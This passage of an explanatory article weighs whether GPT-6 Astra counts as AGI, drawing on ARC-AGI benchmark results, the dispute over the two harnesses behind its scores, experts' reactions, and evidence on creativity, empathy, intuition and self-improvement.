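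François Chollet, who created the benchmark, also denied that o3 was AGI. He called it a big milestone but said it still failed a "fair number" of simple tasks (Goldman, 2024, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's new o3 'reasoning' models begin the 'next phase'*). In its post, ARC Prize proposed a different standard, under which AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

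The release of o3 in April 2025 partly answered Bennett and Perrier's question. OpenAI confirmed that this was not the version ARC Prize had tested in December. At a medium setting, the released model scored 53% on the original puzzles and about 3% on their harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, where the average person scored 60%. On this evidence, o3 was much less adaptable than an average person.

### From o3 to GPT-6 Astra

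OpenAI's later models improved quickly. The table uses ARC Prize's own tests, including those in its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and *Results*.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview | December 2024 | 75.7% or 87.5% | – | – |
| o3 as released (medium) | April 2025 | 53% | about 3% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | spring 2026 | – | – | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
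| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it. Players are scored on how many actions they need compared with human testers, so trying actions at random scores poorly. In one set of runs, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

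Astra has two scores because ARC Prize ran it in two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model, and it controls, among other things, what the model can remember between moves. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it keep any notes it writes. The other harness also preserves OpenAI's hidden record of the model's reasoning and condenses long histories. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the other.

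OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard harness discarded the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

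Which of Astra's scores is fairer depends on the comparison. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the standard harness. The like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, and that is still a very large improvement. For a comparison with people, 99.9% is arguably fairer, since human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago. But a person who had to rely on notes would soon learn to write good ones, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way.

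Other companies' models have since caught up. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reached 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 97.72%. ARC Prize's list gives one score per model without naming the harness. Its score for GPT-6 matches the result from the more generous harness, so these scores may come from that harness too.

The same list contains a good reason not to treat any of these tests as a test of AGI. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Finding the rule behind a few worked examples is evidently a different skill from learning a game by playing it, and a model that does both well could still fail at a third kind of learning. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of what people have to learn.

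### The dispute over Astra

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was less cautious. He told reporters at the launch that when people look back for the moment AGI arrived, "I think it might be about this model". He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. A few days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, noting that Astra had trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2026). He had declared it once before that year, when, according to TechSpot, he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw.

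Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. He did, since Nvidia sells the chips, but that doesn't make him wrong. Marcus's better objection, quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, was that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Without a definition, nobody can check the claim. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage devised their own test of ten very different tasks, in which success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester complains that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI.

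Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, raised an objection more relevant to The Conversation's definition. He told Information Age he would eat his hat if there weren't trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. If "any intellectual task" is taken literally, one such failure would disqualify Astra. Walsh didn't name one, but there may be some in drawing, since Astra fell short on most of the picture prompts in *GenOlympiad*. An eight-year-old might also fail to draw 23 dice that add up to 131, but a patient adult could do it with a pencil.

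The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra with the many tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. It found no generally accepted test of AGI and noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions. The available results are uneven. OpenAI reports 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate ordinary computer software. Uneven scores don't rule out AGI by themselves, because the tests differ in difficulty and people's abilities are uneven too. But they make it hard to infer general ability from one impressive result.

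TNW reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 at launch on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same score. The large jump on ARC-AGI-3 therefore came with no overall gain on a broader set of tasks.

Before Astra, the San Diego academics argued in Nature that AGI already existed. As Johnson explains, they object to the requirement that makes The Conversation's definition so demanding, that a machine be able to do every cognitive task, because no individual human can do that. They don't require a body either, and they point out that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. They also don't think AI's false statements disqualify it, because people have false memories and biases.

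They proposed three levels of evidence rather than a single test. The levels are holding an adequate conversation, performing at an expert level in several fields, and making revolutionary scientific discoveries. They thought language models had reached the first two and that AGI didn't require the third, which few humans reach.

This is a good argument against requiring one system to match the best human at everything. It is less convincing when the system fails at tasks almost anyone can do, which are the tasks Walsh and Chollet care about. Astra is AGI by the San Diego standard but probably not by The Conversation's. To show that it meets the second standard, supporters would have to show that tasks like Walsh's no longer exist. Mirjalili's own phrase, "more generalised AI", sets a much lower bar, which current models clearly meet.

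### Creativity

Of the abilities Mirjalili thought AI lacked, creativity is the one with the strongest evidence that AI now has it. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture says that if a network of points and lines has no single line holding two parts together, one can always choose a set of loops that together use every line exactly twice. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since the 1970s, so the model could not have copied the answer from its training data. The model may have combined known techniques, but most human mathematicians do that too.

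In September 2026 OpenAI also published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. This is weaker evidence of Astra's abilities than the timing suggests, because a more capable internal model found the proof, as the AGI Society points out. Astra helped to formalise and verify it.

The Lovelace Test, which the AGI Society includes in its comparison, defines creativity without relying on mathematics. A machine passes if it originates something its designers cannot explain by its design. That was a demanding standard when people wrote programs line by line. But Leon Bergen, one of the San Diego authors, says nobody has a detailed account of how language models acquired their abilities. The test may therefore be too easy now, since even a bad poem could pass.

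If creativity means producing original, high-quality work, AI has met this requirement in mathematics. That doesn't show that it can write a great novel, but Mirjalili didn't require that, and few creative people excel in more than one field.

### Empathy and intuition

Language models may have had empathy when Mirjalili said they didn't, if empathy means replying in a way that people find caring. In a study John Ayers and colleagues published in JAMA Internal Medicine in April 2023, the month of his answer, health professionals read ChatGPT's and doctors' replies to 195 medical questions from Reddit, without knowing which were which. They rated about 45% of ChatGPT's replies as empathetic or very empathetic, and under 5% of the doctors'. The doctors were answering strangers in their spare time, often briefly, so they may do better with their own patients.

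Models have also become very good at passing for people in conversation. In a Turing test that San Diego researchers reported in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the actual humans. This is only indirect evidence about empathy, because the judges were trying to identify the human and weren't rating kindness.

None of this evidence shows whether a model feels anything. If Mirjalili meant feeling, neither comparisons of written replies nor higher scores on the benchmarks here can show whether a model meets his standard.

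Intuition is even harder to test, but in one sense of the word, o3 already had it in 2024. ARC Prize described the system as "intuition-guided" search, in which the language model steers towards the chains of thought it has learned to treat as promising.

Another common meaning of intuition is getting the right answer without working through the steps. Astra still scored 96.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the more generous harness with its reasoning setting at "none", which looks a bit like intuition, although the model could still build on its earlier work in the game. In the standard harness, its notes were full of explicit rules, coordinates and plans, which looked more like working through steps. Neither result is relevant if intuition means a feel for other people or for which questions are worth asking.

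### Self-improvement

AI now helps make AI, though not yet with the "minimal to no human involvement" that Mirjalili predicted. Axios reports that Astra was the first model for which OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising its training.

People still did a lot of the work on Astra. OpenAI's staff chose to teach it to stay within what users intended, and they delayed its release to add safety tests after finding that its hacking abilities could reach the company's "critical" threshold. The training run also needed more than 100,000 processors at a site in Texas, which a model can't yet arrange for itself.

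Astra can improve its own tools. When ARC Prize gave it somewhere to run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and for predicting guards' movements. These programs gave it better software to use, but its parameters stayed the same, so the model itself didn't become more intelligent.

So models have not met this standard, although Mirjalili didn't say how little human work would count as "minimal". ARC Prize is still considering how a benchmark could measure self-improvement. Mirjalili expected human-like abilities to come before self-improvement, but models are already helping to train their successors while researchers disagree about whether today's models have those abilities.
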